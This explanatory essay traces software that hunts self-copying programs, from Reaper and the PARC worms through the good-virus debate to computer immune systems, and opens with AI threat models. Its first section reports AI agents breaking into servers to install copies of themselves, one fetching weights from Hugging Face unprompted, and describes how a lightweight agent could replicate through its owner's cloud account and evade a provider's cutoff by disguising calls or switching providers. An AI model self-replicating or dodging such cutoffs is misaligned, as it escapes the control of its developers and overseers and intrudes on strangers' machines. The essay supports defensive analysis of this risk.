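# Counter-replicators and defensive agents that hunt rogue software copies

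## Software that hunts other software: the basic ideas

A counter-replicator is a program that copies itself from machine to machine to find and remove another self-copying program. The idea dates to the early 1970s, when a program named Reaper moved across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and deleted copies of an experimental program named Creeper. In 2003 the worm Welchia broke into strangers' computers to delete a rival worm. In 2023 police removed the criminal program Qakbot from infected machines without releasing a program that spread itself. Some researchers now propose using defensive AI to hunt AI systems that copy themselves outside human control.

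That proposal involves AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose each step and carry it out with tools such as a command line or a web browser. A hunter agent is an AI agent sent to find and remove rogue copies, whether or not it copies itself. Its builders would face most of the problems that Reaper's successors ran into, so the older vocabulary is still useful.

### Worms, holes and botnets

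A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without any action by a user. A virus also copies itself, but according to IEEE's *Worm*, it has to attach itself to an existing program or file to travel. A security glossary from the University of South Alabama drops the distinction as no longer relevant, because a single piece of modern malware (malicious software) often combines the traits of several types. The distinction is still useful here because a program that can spread without anyone opening a file can do so at machine speed.

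A worm usually needs an exploit to get into a computer. The Center for Internet Security's *Terms & Definitions* describes an exploit as any object, such as a piece of code, that can take advantage of a vulnerability in a program or operating system. A patch is an update that closes the vulnerability, so that exploit stops working on a machine once the owner installs the patch.

A botnet is a set of infected computers that take orders from an operator through a command server. Worms can build botnets, but a worm doesn't need a command server to spread. If it runs entirely on the instructions it carries, no outsider can send it a command to stop.

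### Why copies come back

Deleting a program from one computer is routine, but removing a population of copies is harder because the remaining copies keep replicating while the defender deletes others.

Rogue software can recover quickly even after a defender destroys almost every copy. Suppose each copy produces one more copy in a fixed time and vulnerable machines remain plentiful. If a defender cuts the population to a fraction *f* of its former size, the population needs log₂(1/*f*) doublings to recover. Destroying 99.9% of the copies therefore sets the population back about ten doublings. Destroying 99.99%, which may be much harder, sets it back a little over three more. A single survivor out of a million copies needs about twenty doublings to restore the million.

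How long a doubling takes depends on the replicator. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents broke into test servers and installed working copies of a language model, taking 30 to 60 minutes per replication. At that rate, ten doublings would take five to ten hours. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers a much slower replicator that runs on cheap household devices and doubles over days, so ten doublings would take weeks. Both figures overstate how fast a replicator would spread. Growth slows as free machines run out, and the test servers each had a deliberately simple weakness, at an address the agent already knew. Still, Air and colleagues compare their replication time with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according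 to the security firm Mandiant. Replication could be much slower than in their experiment and still be faster than detection.

If a defender deletes a worm but leaves open the security hole it used, any surviving copy can reinfect the machine, and the defender has to delete it again. A defender that also patches the hole can prevent reinfection on that machine, but patching a stranger's computer is a bigger intrusion than removing a file because it changes software the owner relies on and may force a restart at a bad moment.

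Patching is also a less reliable defense than it used to be. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that traditional worms such as WannaCry exploited predetermined vulnerabilities, so patching those vulnerabilities could halt the spread. They built a worm that uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. To protect a computer against this worm, the owner would have to fix every weakness the model can find.

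Anyone who still has the code and a reason to use it can restart a population, even if no copies survive on victims' computers. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year, as the 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* notes.

### Three ways to clean a machine that belongs to someone else

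An owner who finds a worm can wipe the disk. Worms are harder to remove from machines whose owners have not noticed them, do not care or cannot be found. Defenders have reached such machines by releasing a program that spreads by itself, by sending an order through the malware's own command channel, or by working through software that the owner had already installed. These methods differ in how the remover gets in, whether it copies itself and who permitted it, and the same three questions recur in every later case.

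A good worm is a counter-replicator that someone releases to clean or patch machines, usually without their owners' consent. It enters through an exploit, as its target did, and can use each machine it cleans as a base for cleaning others. Its appeal is that it can reach computers nobody maintains, which tend to stay infected longest. But it can fail to reach infected machines if the first worm closed the hole it came through, and it enters healthy machines as well as infected ones because it has to break in before it can check for an infection. Its author also faces the reverse of the problem in the previous section, because calling off a good worm means finding every copy of it.

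Command-channel removal gets rid of malware without breaking into the infected computers. Computers in a botnet contact a command server for instructions. If police take over that server, or redirect the traffic to one of their own, they can reply with a command to stop or uninstall the malware. The command does not spread from the computers that receive it. The method is also selective, since uninfected computers have no reason to contact the server. A court typically gives permission in place of the owners. The method works only if the malware takes remote commands and the police can produce one it will accept. An uninstall command by itself also does not fix the vulnerability that let the malware in.

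A resident agent is software that a machine's owner has installed, such as antivirus software or the monitoring programs that companies put on their staff's computers. The agent's maker can send it a description of a new worm and have it delete any copies it finds. Resident agents have the clearest permission to be on a machine, but their coverage is the poorest because neglected machines are the least likely to have one. Malware that gains full control of a computer may also switch the agent off.

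| Method | How it gets in | Does it copy itself? | Who permitted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good worm | Through an exploit, often the one its target used | Yes | Usually nobody |
| Command-channel removal | Through the channel by which the target receives orders | No | Usually a court, in place of the owner |
| Resident agent | The owner installed it beforehand | No | The owner |

Governments face these limits too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US national security officials. In the scenario, they learned that a huge cyberattack came from AI agents spreading through the world's networks. Players observed that the government could do little on its own to watch the agents and would depend on information from the owners and operators of the affected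 networks. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. Judgements made in a two-hour game are weak evidence about what would work, but they are better evidence that the US government lacks a resident agent on most of the machines that would matter.

Putting an AI model inside the remover doesn't settle any of the three questions. A hunter agent that patrols a company's network at the company's request is still a resident agent, and one that breaks into strangers' servers and installs itself there is still a good worm, no matter how well it judges what to delete.

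### What a rogue AI would copy

Rogue AI here means an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. This is broader than "loss of control", a term that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, reserve for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that leaves its test environment and is switched off the same afternoon has gone rogue, but it does not meet the report's definition. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from AI systems breaking into other people's computers and out of their own containment, which had already happened.

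Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. The complaint is reasonable if the word suggests rebellion, but it can also describe what a system did without implying why. This definition does exclude one important case, an AI worm that a criminal releases on purpose. The worm is doing what its user intended, but removing it is much the same task as removing a rogue system.

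The task depends on what the system copies. It may copy its model weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, but weights do nothing on their own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI system as having replicated only when it deploys a complete, working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy consisted of the weights, the prompt that set the agent's goal, and the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results.

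Nearly all of that bulk is weights. The largest model they copied has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes, close to one byte per parameter. It ran on two H100s, data-centre chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour as a pair. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses the example of a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, which comes to a terabyte. Uploading a terabyte over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits a second, takes more than nine days.

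The other possibility is to copy the agent without copying the model. The essay's example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by describing its personality and aims. The framework is free to download, and the model runs on the computers of the company that supplies it. To copy itself, such an agent can use its owner's cloud account to rent a server, download the framework, send the text files across and start the new instance. The files upload in a fraction of a second, and the server can be cheap because it never runs the model.

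An agent this light depends on a model provider, because every copy has to keep calling the provider's model. If the provider can recognise these calls, it can refuse them and so disable all the copies that use its model, without knowing where any of them are. Recognising them is difficult, since from outside such an agent resembles any other web application that calls a language model. The essay also points out that an agent can disguise its calls or switch to another provider, and that more models will become good enough to run one. It still predicts that this kind of replicator will appear sooner than one built on stolen frontier weights, and will do less harm.

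A copy that carries its own weights does not depend on a commercial provider. The worm built by Guan and colleagues runs openly published models on the machines it captures, so a provider's refusals and usage limits have no effect on it. Agents that run on closed commercial models cannot carry their own weights, which stay on the provider's computers unless someone steals them. The need for strong hardware still limits copies that carry their weights, but that limit is weakening. In tests by Zhou and Freeman, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, and they think small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as off-brand television boxes.

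Some replicators combine these approaches. In a minority of successful runs, the agents tested by Air and colleagues skipped the long transfer of weights and had the new machine download them from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, though nobody had suggested this. A replicator that does this has to send little more than a set of text files to the new machine, and it needs nobody's permission to run after the download. Hugging Face could block the download, which would slow new copies but leave existing ones running.

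The provider of a closed model can stop many copies of a replicator that relies on it without entering any of their machines, which makes its role roughly like that of the command server in a botnet. The copies' text files stay on the disk and will work again if someone connects them to another model. A replicator that runs on its own weights has no such provider, so someone has to deal with each machine. The owner or hosting company can switch it off, a resident agent can delete the copy, or a hunter can break in.

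## The first hunter programs and the dispute over useful viruses, 1971–1994

Reaper, the earliest known hunter program, could enter computers without breaking in because they already ran software that accepted travelling programs. Their operators had agreed to install that software.

### Creeper and Reaper

The account closest to the events is a short history near the end of a 1982 paper by Shoch and Hupp on another subject, *The "Worm" Programs*. Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, built Creeper as a demonstration for Tenex, an operating system that some ARPANET computers ran. Creeper started to print a file, stopped, found another Tenex machine, opened a connection and transferred itself there with its files and current state. It then resumed on the new machine, so it ran on only one computer at a time. Ray Tomlinson wrote a later version that sometimes copied itself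 as well as moving. Reaper, a companion to that version, moved through the network, looked for copies of Creeper and tried to log them out. Shoch and Hupp compiled this history with help from friends who had worked on the ARPANET, and they warned that it was probably not complete or fully accurate.

In an email interview some four decades later, *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper "Virus"*, Tomlinson told a blogger, js, how the programs moved between machines. Thomas had a contract to develop RSEXEC, a system for moving work to a computer that was less busy or already held the data. A program could package itself and its data and send the package to RSEXEC on another machine, which unpacked and started it. Creeper showed that this worked, and Reaper travelled the same way.

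Tomlinson gave two reasons for writing Reaper. The first was that a program that copies itself might have a bug and go on jumping from site to site forever, so something had to be able to end it. When asked directly about his motive, he said it was "purely to get the satisfaction of having done it". He also noticed that Reaper needed a way to know when it had finished, a problem that every later hunter shares. Only about 28 machines ran Tenex, so Reaper could keep a list and visit them all. But a copy of Creeper could in principle jump to a machine that Reaper had already checked, and Tomlinson did not explain how Reaper dealt with that.

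Popular retellings usually date Creeper to 1971, while Shoch and Hupp say only that the ARPANET work took place in the early 1970s. The retellings also call Creeper the first computer virus and say that it infected machines, a word Tomlinson rejected as "journalistically interesting, but inaccurate". He said his group ran it only a few times, mostly on their own computers, and that it caused no problems. Shoch and Hupp's 1982 history does not include the message "I'm the Creeper: catch me if you can", and the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, writes only that Creeper "supposedly" printed it. Some accounts also call Reaper the first helpful worm. Shoch and Hupp describe it as moving but do not mention it copying itself, so it may have been a hunter without being a counter-replicator in the strict sense.

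js asked Tomlinson whether a modern Reaper could clear today's viruses from networks. He replied that he had now thought about it for about 45 seconds and did not think it was practical.

### The worms at Xerox PARC

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. They used the word "worm" for a single computation spread over several machines, with a copy of the program, or "segment", on each. The segments sent each other status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others started a replacement on a free machine.

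To recruit a machine, a segment queried one computer after another until one replied that it was free. The segment then sent that computer a request to restart over the network and supplied its own program as the startup file. Nobody could force an Alto to restart from outside, so recruitment depended on the machine accepting the request. The researchers also built the worms without any software that could write to a local disk, because people sometimes left disks in their drives overnight.

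The worms had harmless uses. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another telephoned people with wake-up calls, and kept its list of calls on several machines so that the failure of one computer would not lose a call. A diagnostic worm loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines to find which pairs had trouble exchanging data.

One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines. Each new segment then crashed before it could signal that it was running, so the surviving segments kept loading the program onto more machines. The researchers could not tell which machines still held live segments,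 and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

They had prepared for this with a separate control program, which sent out a special packet that made every running worm stop, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity ceased, but 100 dead machines remained around the building. A crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network, so someone had to restart each one in person.

The stop order worked because every live segment was on a network the researchers could reach and the fault had not damaged the code that received the order. A slightly different corruption might have produced copies that still spread but no longer responded to it.

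The paper concludes that controlling growth was the biggest problem in managing a worm. Bugs were one cause, but a worm could also grow too large even when the program worked correctly. For example, if a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnected the equipment in the middle, each segment would treat the other as failed and start a replacement. When the connection returned, there would be two worms of two segments each. To limit such growth, the researchers had segments exchange more information, and a segment that kept missing reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also built a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran without fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

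This episode later became a cautionary tale and was exaggerated in retelling. Bontchev wrote in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that worms left overnight often got out of control and that this forced the two researchers to give up. The researchers did report other unstable worms, but they said they brought the problem under control and continued their work.

### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

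Fred Cohen, who ran early experiments with computer viruses in 1983, argued in *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* (1991) and two 1994 books that the technology deserved fair consideration. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he defined a benevolent virus as "simply a virus that is used for good purposes" and added that good and bad depend on context. Most of those he had in mind were reproducing programs with no known malicious side effects.

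Cohen's main practical example was the maintenance virus, which would do dull jobs that take up system administrators' time, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors. It would spread itself to the machines that needed this work, so administrators would not have to install it on each one. Cohen said it was otherwise the same as any other program.

In Bontchev's description of the design, each copy checked for a file with a particular name, which an administrator created to authorize the virus. Copies also recorded how much work they had done, and a mechanism removed those that did too little, so the population would shrink when there was less to clean up. Deleting the authorization files would shut down the whole system.

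Cohen told Alive that it was unethical to claim that no benevolent viruses exist, since there were published examples. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a virus. He informally defined a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly modified. His mathematical definition covers any sequence of symbols that later appears elsewhere on a computer's tape. Bontchev objected that this includes a compiler compiling its own source code, and even an ordinary disk-copying program on a disk that someone is copying. Under such a broad definition, harmless viruses are common. Bontchev thought this difference in definition was the main reason the two camps disagreed.

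It was not the only reason, because the maintenance virus really would have spread from machine to machine. Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. According to the web page *Are There Good Viruses?*, he had not paid out when the page was written.

### Bontchev's twelve objections

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, presented a paper on beneficial viruses at a conference in 1994. He had asked members of Virus-L, an online forum about viruses, why they thought such a virus was a bad idea, and he sorted their answers into twelve objections. He did not argue over whether each objection was reasonable. He reasoned that users who held these objections would accept a program only if it met all of them.

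Bontchev's first bad example was the anti-virus virus, a program that attacks viruses by spreading like one. Such programs already existed. Den_Zuko removed the Brain virus and took its place, and newer versions of Yankee_Doodle replaced older ones. Other authors had written viruses solely to remove known viruses from infected files, but users rejected these as just as unwelcome as the rest. By Bontchev's count, ten of the twelve objections applied to anti-virus viruses.

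The most basic technical objection is loss of control. An author cannot predict where a virus will go, and it may reach a system that did not exist when the author tested it. Bontchev answered that the program must not spread unless someone asks for it. A producer would place it in a public repository and announce it with a digital signature, which proves cryptographically who issued a file and that nobody has altered it. An administrator who wanted it would post a signed invitation naming the program, the site and the point of entry. The program and the receiving computer would then verify each other's identity, and the program would do nothing without a verified invitation.

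Most of his other technical conditions build on this arrangement. Anti-virus software that watches for changed files will flag good and bad viruses alike, and a false alarm wastes as much of users' time as a real infection. A beneficial virus must therefore be a self-contained worm that does not modify other programs. This also protects programs that check themselves for changes and refuse to run if they find any. To avoid wasting resources, the worm must keep only one copy per machine and use negligible memory and processing time.

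A bug in a virus is hard to fix because its author has to find and replace every copy. Bontchev therefore required that copies travel only through the official network and accept signed orders to update or terminate. Without signatures, an attacker could switch off a program that a site depended on.

Permission has to come before the virus arrives, because having it ask on the spot, though simpler, can be dangerous. Bontchev gave the example of a virus that pauses an urgent program on a hospital's life-support computer to ask whether it may proceed. If nobody is there to answer, the patient may die.

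Changing other people's data without authority is widely considered wrong and is illegal in many countries, but inviting the worm in gives it that authority. Altering commercial software can also leave the owner without technical support. Bontchev's group had helped a sight-impaired lawyer whose supplier refused to assist with his screen-enlarging program until he removed a fairly harmless virus and reinstalled from clean originals. To meet these objections, the worm must modify only what it has explicit permission to modify.

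An attacker could also turn a good virus into a carrier for malicious code, but digital signatures would expose an altered copy. Because the program enters a machine only when invited and has no means of breaking in, studying it would give an attacker no new way into anyone's machine. A good worm that enters through an exploit lacks this protection because its code contains a working method of attack.

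Bontchev had no easy answer to the complaint that talking about good viruses gives malicious authors an excuse. He recommended that legitimate researchers condemn such authors, legislators punish malicious virus writing, and people hold authors partly responsible when their programs turn up where nobody wants them.

One psychological objection was that users want to feel in control of their computers. Bontchev thought that control was largely an illusion but worth preserving, so he wanted the program to keep a full record of what it had done and be easy to deactivate. The last objection was to the word "virus" itself, which he proposed to avoid.

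He admitted that nobody could build the full scheme yet, because reliable ways of distributing cryptographic keys were not in wide use.

### Does any useful task need self-copying?

Critics said that an ordinary program can do anything a beneficial virus can do, without the risks of replication. Cryptography cannot answer this objection, which sets it apart from the other technical ones. Bontchev required that beneficial viruses be used for tasks that self-copying code performs better, but he conceded that there were not many.

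Cohen's maintenance virus fails this test because computers on a network normally delete their own temporary files on a schedule, so the work is already spread across the machines. The virus would only add the load of copying, running and deleting itself. Bontchev also found it insecure, because it checked the invitation file by name alone and an attacker could easily rewrite its scripts.

Bontchev's own best example was updating anti-virus software across a company with thousands of PCs. When a PC logs in, software on the network checks which version it has and offers a newer one if necessary. A user may refuse, but then the PC cannot join the network. This is useful, and WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) observed that anti-virus updating came to work largely this way. But it is a weak argument for self-copying, because the update comes from a server and a PC that receives it need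 not pass it on. In practice, the system is a resident agent with a good update mechanism. Bontchev noted that small changes to login scripts would be enough to build it, and that most people would not call it a virus.

A deeper problem is that the invitation makes a worm acceptable by keeping it off machines whose owners have not asked for it, and those neglected machines were the main reason for wanting a worm. An administrator who can post a signed invitation can also install a patch. Schneier (2008) argues in *Benevolent Worms* that a worm is attractive because it turns the tedious social work of persuading people to patch into a technical problem, and he considers that to be what is wrong with it.

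The remaining case is an emergency, in which malware is spreading through machines whose owners do not answer. Bontchev's conditions make no exception for this, because they don't allow entry without an invitation. The mounting damage may be a reasonable argument for entering without consent, but it doesn't yet show that the remedy has to copy itself, since a defender could enter every machine from outside.

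Speed is a weaker reason for self-copying than it looks. If cleaning a machine takes one minute, one sender needs about ten weeks to clean 100,000 machines. A worm whose population doubles every minute needs about 17 minutes, if every copy finds a new target at once. But a defender with a thousand senders needs only 100 minutes and can stop all of them at any time.

The better reason for self-copying is that it can reach more machines. Some computers accept connections only from their neighbours on an internal network, so a central sender cannot reach them, but a worm already inside the network might. This is the one case in which self-copying does something ordinary distribution can't easily do. These machines are also the hardest to control, because a defender who cannot send them a patch may be unable to send them a stop order either. An expiry date in each copy would help, since it needs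 no message from outside. One of the PARC worms had a timer that made segments quit after a random interval, though the researchers added it to test how well the worm recovered. But a timer can fail like any other code, and the corrupted worm at PARC shows how a damaged copy can keep spreading after other parts of it have failed.

Replication may be necessary in an emergency on unreachable machines, but the objections about control, bugs and consent still fully apply. Welchia later put those objections to the test when it spread to strangers' computers.

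## Computer immune systems, from 1993

Reaper's author knew which program it had to find, but someone defending against a new virus doesn't know what to look for. By the early 1990s, new viruses were appearing every day, and two research groups turned to immunology for ideas. At the University of New Mexico, Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues worked on detecting intruders that nobody had described before. At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues tried to automate the whole response, from catching a new virus to removing it from every machine it had reached.

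The vertebrate immune system appealed to both groups because it copes with infections it has never encountered and has no central command. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, listed the properties they hoped to copy. These included defenses spread over many components, differences between protected machines, and no component that the others must trust. The list also included imperfect detection and disposability, which are harder to accept in a computer. Disposability works in a body because losing a cell does little harm, but few users are willing to lose a program.

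They mainly borrowed the distinction between self and nonself. For a computer, self is the machine's normal activity or contents, and nonself is everything else. The body learns this distinction partly through T cells, immune cells whose receptors have largely random shapes. The thymus, an organ in the chest, destroys young T cells that bind to the body's own proteins, so the survivors should react only to something foreign. Immunologists call this negative selection.

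### Negative selection as an algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, adapted negative selection to detect changes to stored data. The algorithm cuts the protected data into segments of equal length, called self strings. It then generates random strings of the same length and discards any that match a self string. The remaining strings become detectors, which the program repeatedly compares with the protected data. Because no detector matched the original data, any match means the data has changed.

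The algorithm counts two strings as a match if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. If it required an exact match, a 32-bit detector would catch only one of about 4.3 billion possible strings.

For example, the 16 bits 1011 0111 0011 0000 are cut into four segments, with *r* set to 2. The algorithm discards the random candidates 1000 and 1100 because both agree with the segment 0000 in their last two positions. The candidate 1101 does not agree with any segment in two consecutive positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0101, the detector agrees with the new segment in three consecutive positions and the program reports a change.

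The data must be clean when the algorithm generates the detectors. It must also stay fairly stable afterwards, because a legitimate edit looks the same to the detectors as an infection. The algorithm does not detect deletions, since removing a string gives the detectors nothing new to match.

### How many detectors it takes

The cost depends on the probability *p* that two random strings match. For strings of length *l* over an alphabet of *m* symbols, Forrest and colleagues use the approximation

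*p* ≈ *m*⁻ʳ × [(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1]

A run of *r* agreeing symbols has probability *m*⁻ʳ at a given position. It can start at the first position, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets, or at any of the *l* − *r* later ones. For a later start, the symbols just before the run must differ, which has probability (*m* − 1)/*m*, because otherwise the formula would count one long run several times.

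If *N* detectors each have probability *p* of matching a random change, they all miss it with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is small, the number of detectors needed is therefore

*N* ≈ −ln *q* / *p*

A random candidate survives comparison with *s* self strings with probability (1 − *p*)ˢ, so the number of candidates the algorithm has to generate is

*N*₀ = *N* / (1 − *p*)ˢ

Suppose the strings are 32 bits long, a match requires 8 consecutive identical bits, and the defender will accept missing one change in ten. Then *p* is about 13/256, or 0.051, and about 45 detectors are enough. (The paper uses the exact value of *p*, 0.0502, and rounds up to 46.) With 100 self strings, about one candidate in 183 survives, so finding 45 detectors takes about 8,300 candidates. With 200 self strings, about one in 34,000 survives, and the number of candidates needed rises to about 1.5 million.

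The formula for *N* does not contain *s*, so the same 45 detectors can in principle protect a file of any size. But the work of finding them doubles with about every 13 extra self strings, and a file of only 800 bytes already contains 200 strings of 32 bits.

A stricter matching rule reduces the number of candidates needed. If the defender raises *r* until *p* is about 1/*s*, more than a third of candidates survive, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the data. But the number of detectors also grows in proportion, to about 2.3 per self string at the same miss rate, so the defender loses the advantage of a small fixed set.

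In experiments on random strings, protecting 128 of them took an average of 34,915 candidates, close to the predicted 33,561, and the detectors caught 84.3% of changes rather than the predicted 90.6%. Real programs were much easier to protect. Forrest and colleagues infected a DOS file of 655 self strings with a simple virus called Timid. With *r* set to 9, ten detectors caught the infection in all 100 trials, and generating them took about 7,300 candidates. For random strings, the formula would require roughly ten million candidates for each detector. Real programs are repetitive, so more candidates qualify as detectors. Timid was also easier to detect because it changed about 76 strings, while the theory assumes only one changes. Small changes were harder to catch. When the researchers altered a single instruction in another program, 50 detectors caught the change only 38% of the time.

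Giving each machine its own random detectors partly makes up for such misses. If one set misses a particular change 26% of the time, five independent sets all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. This helps against a virus that infects many machines, because any machine that detects it can warn the rest, although the first machines infected may still miss it. An attacker who learns to evade one machine's detectors also can't rely on the same method to evade another's.

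A match shows that something has changed, but not whether the change was to the data or the detector, what caused it, or how to undo it. A hunter program has to identify what to remove, and IBM's project concentrated on that part of the problem.

### IBM's automatic cure

Kephart thought that the self–nonself distinction was a poor guide to which software is harmful. People install and update programs all the time, and a system that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject those programs too. Rejecting a harmless foreign substance rarely hurts the body, but a false positive on a computer can lead someone to erase a good program or give up on anti-virus software altogether. His design, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), therefore treated an unfamiliar change only as a reason to investigate.

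Monitors on each machine looked for altered files and for behaviour typical of viruses. If they found something suspicious, a scanner checked for known viruses. If it recognised none, the system tried to obtain a sample by running, copying and opening decoy programs, whose only purpose was to become infected. A decoy that changed almost certainly contained a virus.

By comparing infected decoys, the system worked out how the virus attached itself to a program and which of its bytes stayed constant. It then chose a signature, typically a sequence of 16 or 24 bytes, that a scanner could use to recognise the virus. To avoid false positives, it estimated how likely each possible signature was to occur in half a gigabyte of ordinary programs and picked the least likely. Knowing how the virus attached itself often made it possible to restore the infected program rather than destroy it, as a killer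 T cell does with an infected cell. Repair was possible because a virus usually leaves its host program working, since a broken program would draw attention to the virus.

Much of this already worked in IBM's laboratory. Over three years, the decoys had captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses, and the automatic extractor had produced signatures for about 1,500. According to Kephart, one expert working half-time could keep up with new viruses, while some competitors employed a dozen or more analysts. A human expert still checked the repair instructions before they went to customers.

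### The kill signal

A cure does little good if it spreads more slowly than the virus. In 1994 customers typically received antivirus updates monthly at best, and many were more than a year behind. Kephart proposed having infected machines warn each other.

The idea came from *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a study of real outbreaks at IBM that found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses. One possible explanation was that staff who found a virus on one computer also checked the computers around it. The study called this a "kill signal" and proposed building it into networks.

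In Kephart's version, a computer that finds a virus removes it and sends its neighbours the virus's signature and any repair information. Each neighbour then checks itself. An infected neighbour cleans itself and forwards the message to its own neighbours, while a clean one keeps the signature as protection against that virus and sends nothing.

Suppose computer A has infected B, B has infected C, and D is a clean neighbour of B. When A finds the virus, it alerts B. B cleans itself and alerts C and D. C also cleans itself and alerts its neighbours, but D only stores the virus's signature. Because only infected machines pass the signal on, it follows the virus's path and stops one step beyond it. This avoids the problem Tomlinson noticed with Reaper, which had to detect when its work was finished.

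The signal spreads like a counter-replicator, since each machine it helps to clean sends out more copies. But it carries only data, and it works only on machines whose owners have installed software that accepts it. It therefore combines the self-copying of a good worm with the permission of a resident agent. Bontchev's invited worm did too, but an administrator had to invite each program by name, while installing IBM's software would have been a standing invitation.

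Requiring permission means the signal reaches fewer machines. If B does not run the software, it does not pass A's message on, so C gets no warning from B, even if C would have accepted one. The signal may also miss an infection that travelled by floppy disk to a machine outside the sender's list of neighbours.

An incorrect signal could do more damage than an incomplete one. If a faulty signature matched a popular word processor, every machine with that program would classify itself as infected, try to remove the program and pass the signal on. The error would spread fastest where the program was most common. Kephart recognised that false positives, bugs or malicious users could all produce erroneous signals, and left safeguards to further work. Theoretical models suggested that the signal would be very effective, especially in sparsely connected networks, but in 1994 it was the only main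 component that IBM had not built.

### What IBM and Symantec deployed

The commercial system sent cures out from a central laboratory instead. In *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, a history of the project, Bussa finds the first signs of this change in 1996, when a magazine described computers sending suspect code to IBM over the internet and receiving a cure in return. Symantec licensed the technology in 1999 under the name Digital Immune System and began selling it in late 2000 as part of Norton AntiVirus Corporate Edition 7.5.

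When the software on a customer's computer found a suspicious file that it could not identify or repair, it sent a sample to the company's administrator. The administrator could remove confidential material, test the file against newer signatures or let the system forward it automatically. The sample then went through a gateway to the analysis center, where machines tried to get it to infect decoy files and derived a signature from the results. If a step failed, a human analyst took over. The finished cure went back to the administrator, who could test it first or let it install on every machine in the company.

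ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999) described a plan in which finding a cure for one customer's virus would produce an update for every customer. Once every machine can get the cure from a central source, machines no longer need to pass it to their neighbours.

Central analysis had to cope with surges in samples. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000) reported that the number reaching an anti-virus company could rise as much as a thousandfold during an epidemic. The gateways were meant to absorb these surges by responding at once to any sample that matched one the center had already analysed, and by holding duplicates of a sample still under analysis until the cure was ready. David Chess, who had proposed the immune system in 1991, said the gateways were harder to build than the parts that looked very difficult.

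The same report compared the new system with Symantec's human analysts, who took six hours to produce a cure for the Melissa virus in March 1999. IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. These analysis times don't show how much the product shortened real outbreaks, which also depended on how soon someone submitted a sample and how quickly customers installed the cure. Bussa pointed out that no signature could restore files that a virus had overwritten, and that the system might fail against a type of virus its laboratory had never seen.

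IBM's immune system eventually became a resident agent backed by a fast laboratory. This design lost the kill signal's ability to spread without a central source, but it made mistakes easier to correct. According to ITWeb's *Symantec launches Norton AntiVirus Corporate Edition 7.5* (2000), administrators could return all their machines to an earlier set of virus definitions from one location. They could not have reversed a kill signal with a faulty signature this way unless someone had added a central control.

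### A detector for network traffic

Forrest's group kept the decentralised approach but monitored network connections instead of files. In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested a system on 50 computers in their department. The system described each connection by the two computers involved and the service they used, such as file transfer, and compressed this into a 49-bit string. Self was the set of connections that normally occurred on the network.

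Each computer had 100 detectors, and a match required 12 consecutive bits. The system created new detectors continually, so what it treated as normal could change over time. It deleted a new detector if it matched any connection during an initial immature period. A detector that survived raised an alarm only after about ten matches within a limited time, so a single unusual connection would not set it off. The first match by any detector lowered the threshold for the others on that computer, which helped catch an attack coming from many places at once.

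Some nonself strings were undetectable because every possible detector that matched them would also match something in self. The designers dealt with these "holes" by having each computer rearrange the bits of the strings in its own random order. A string that was undetectable on one computer might then be detectable on another.

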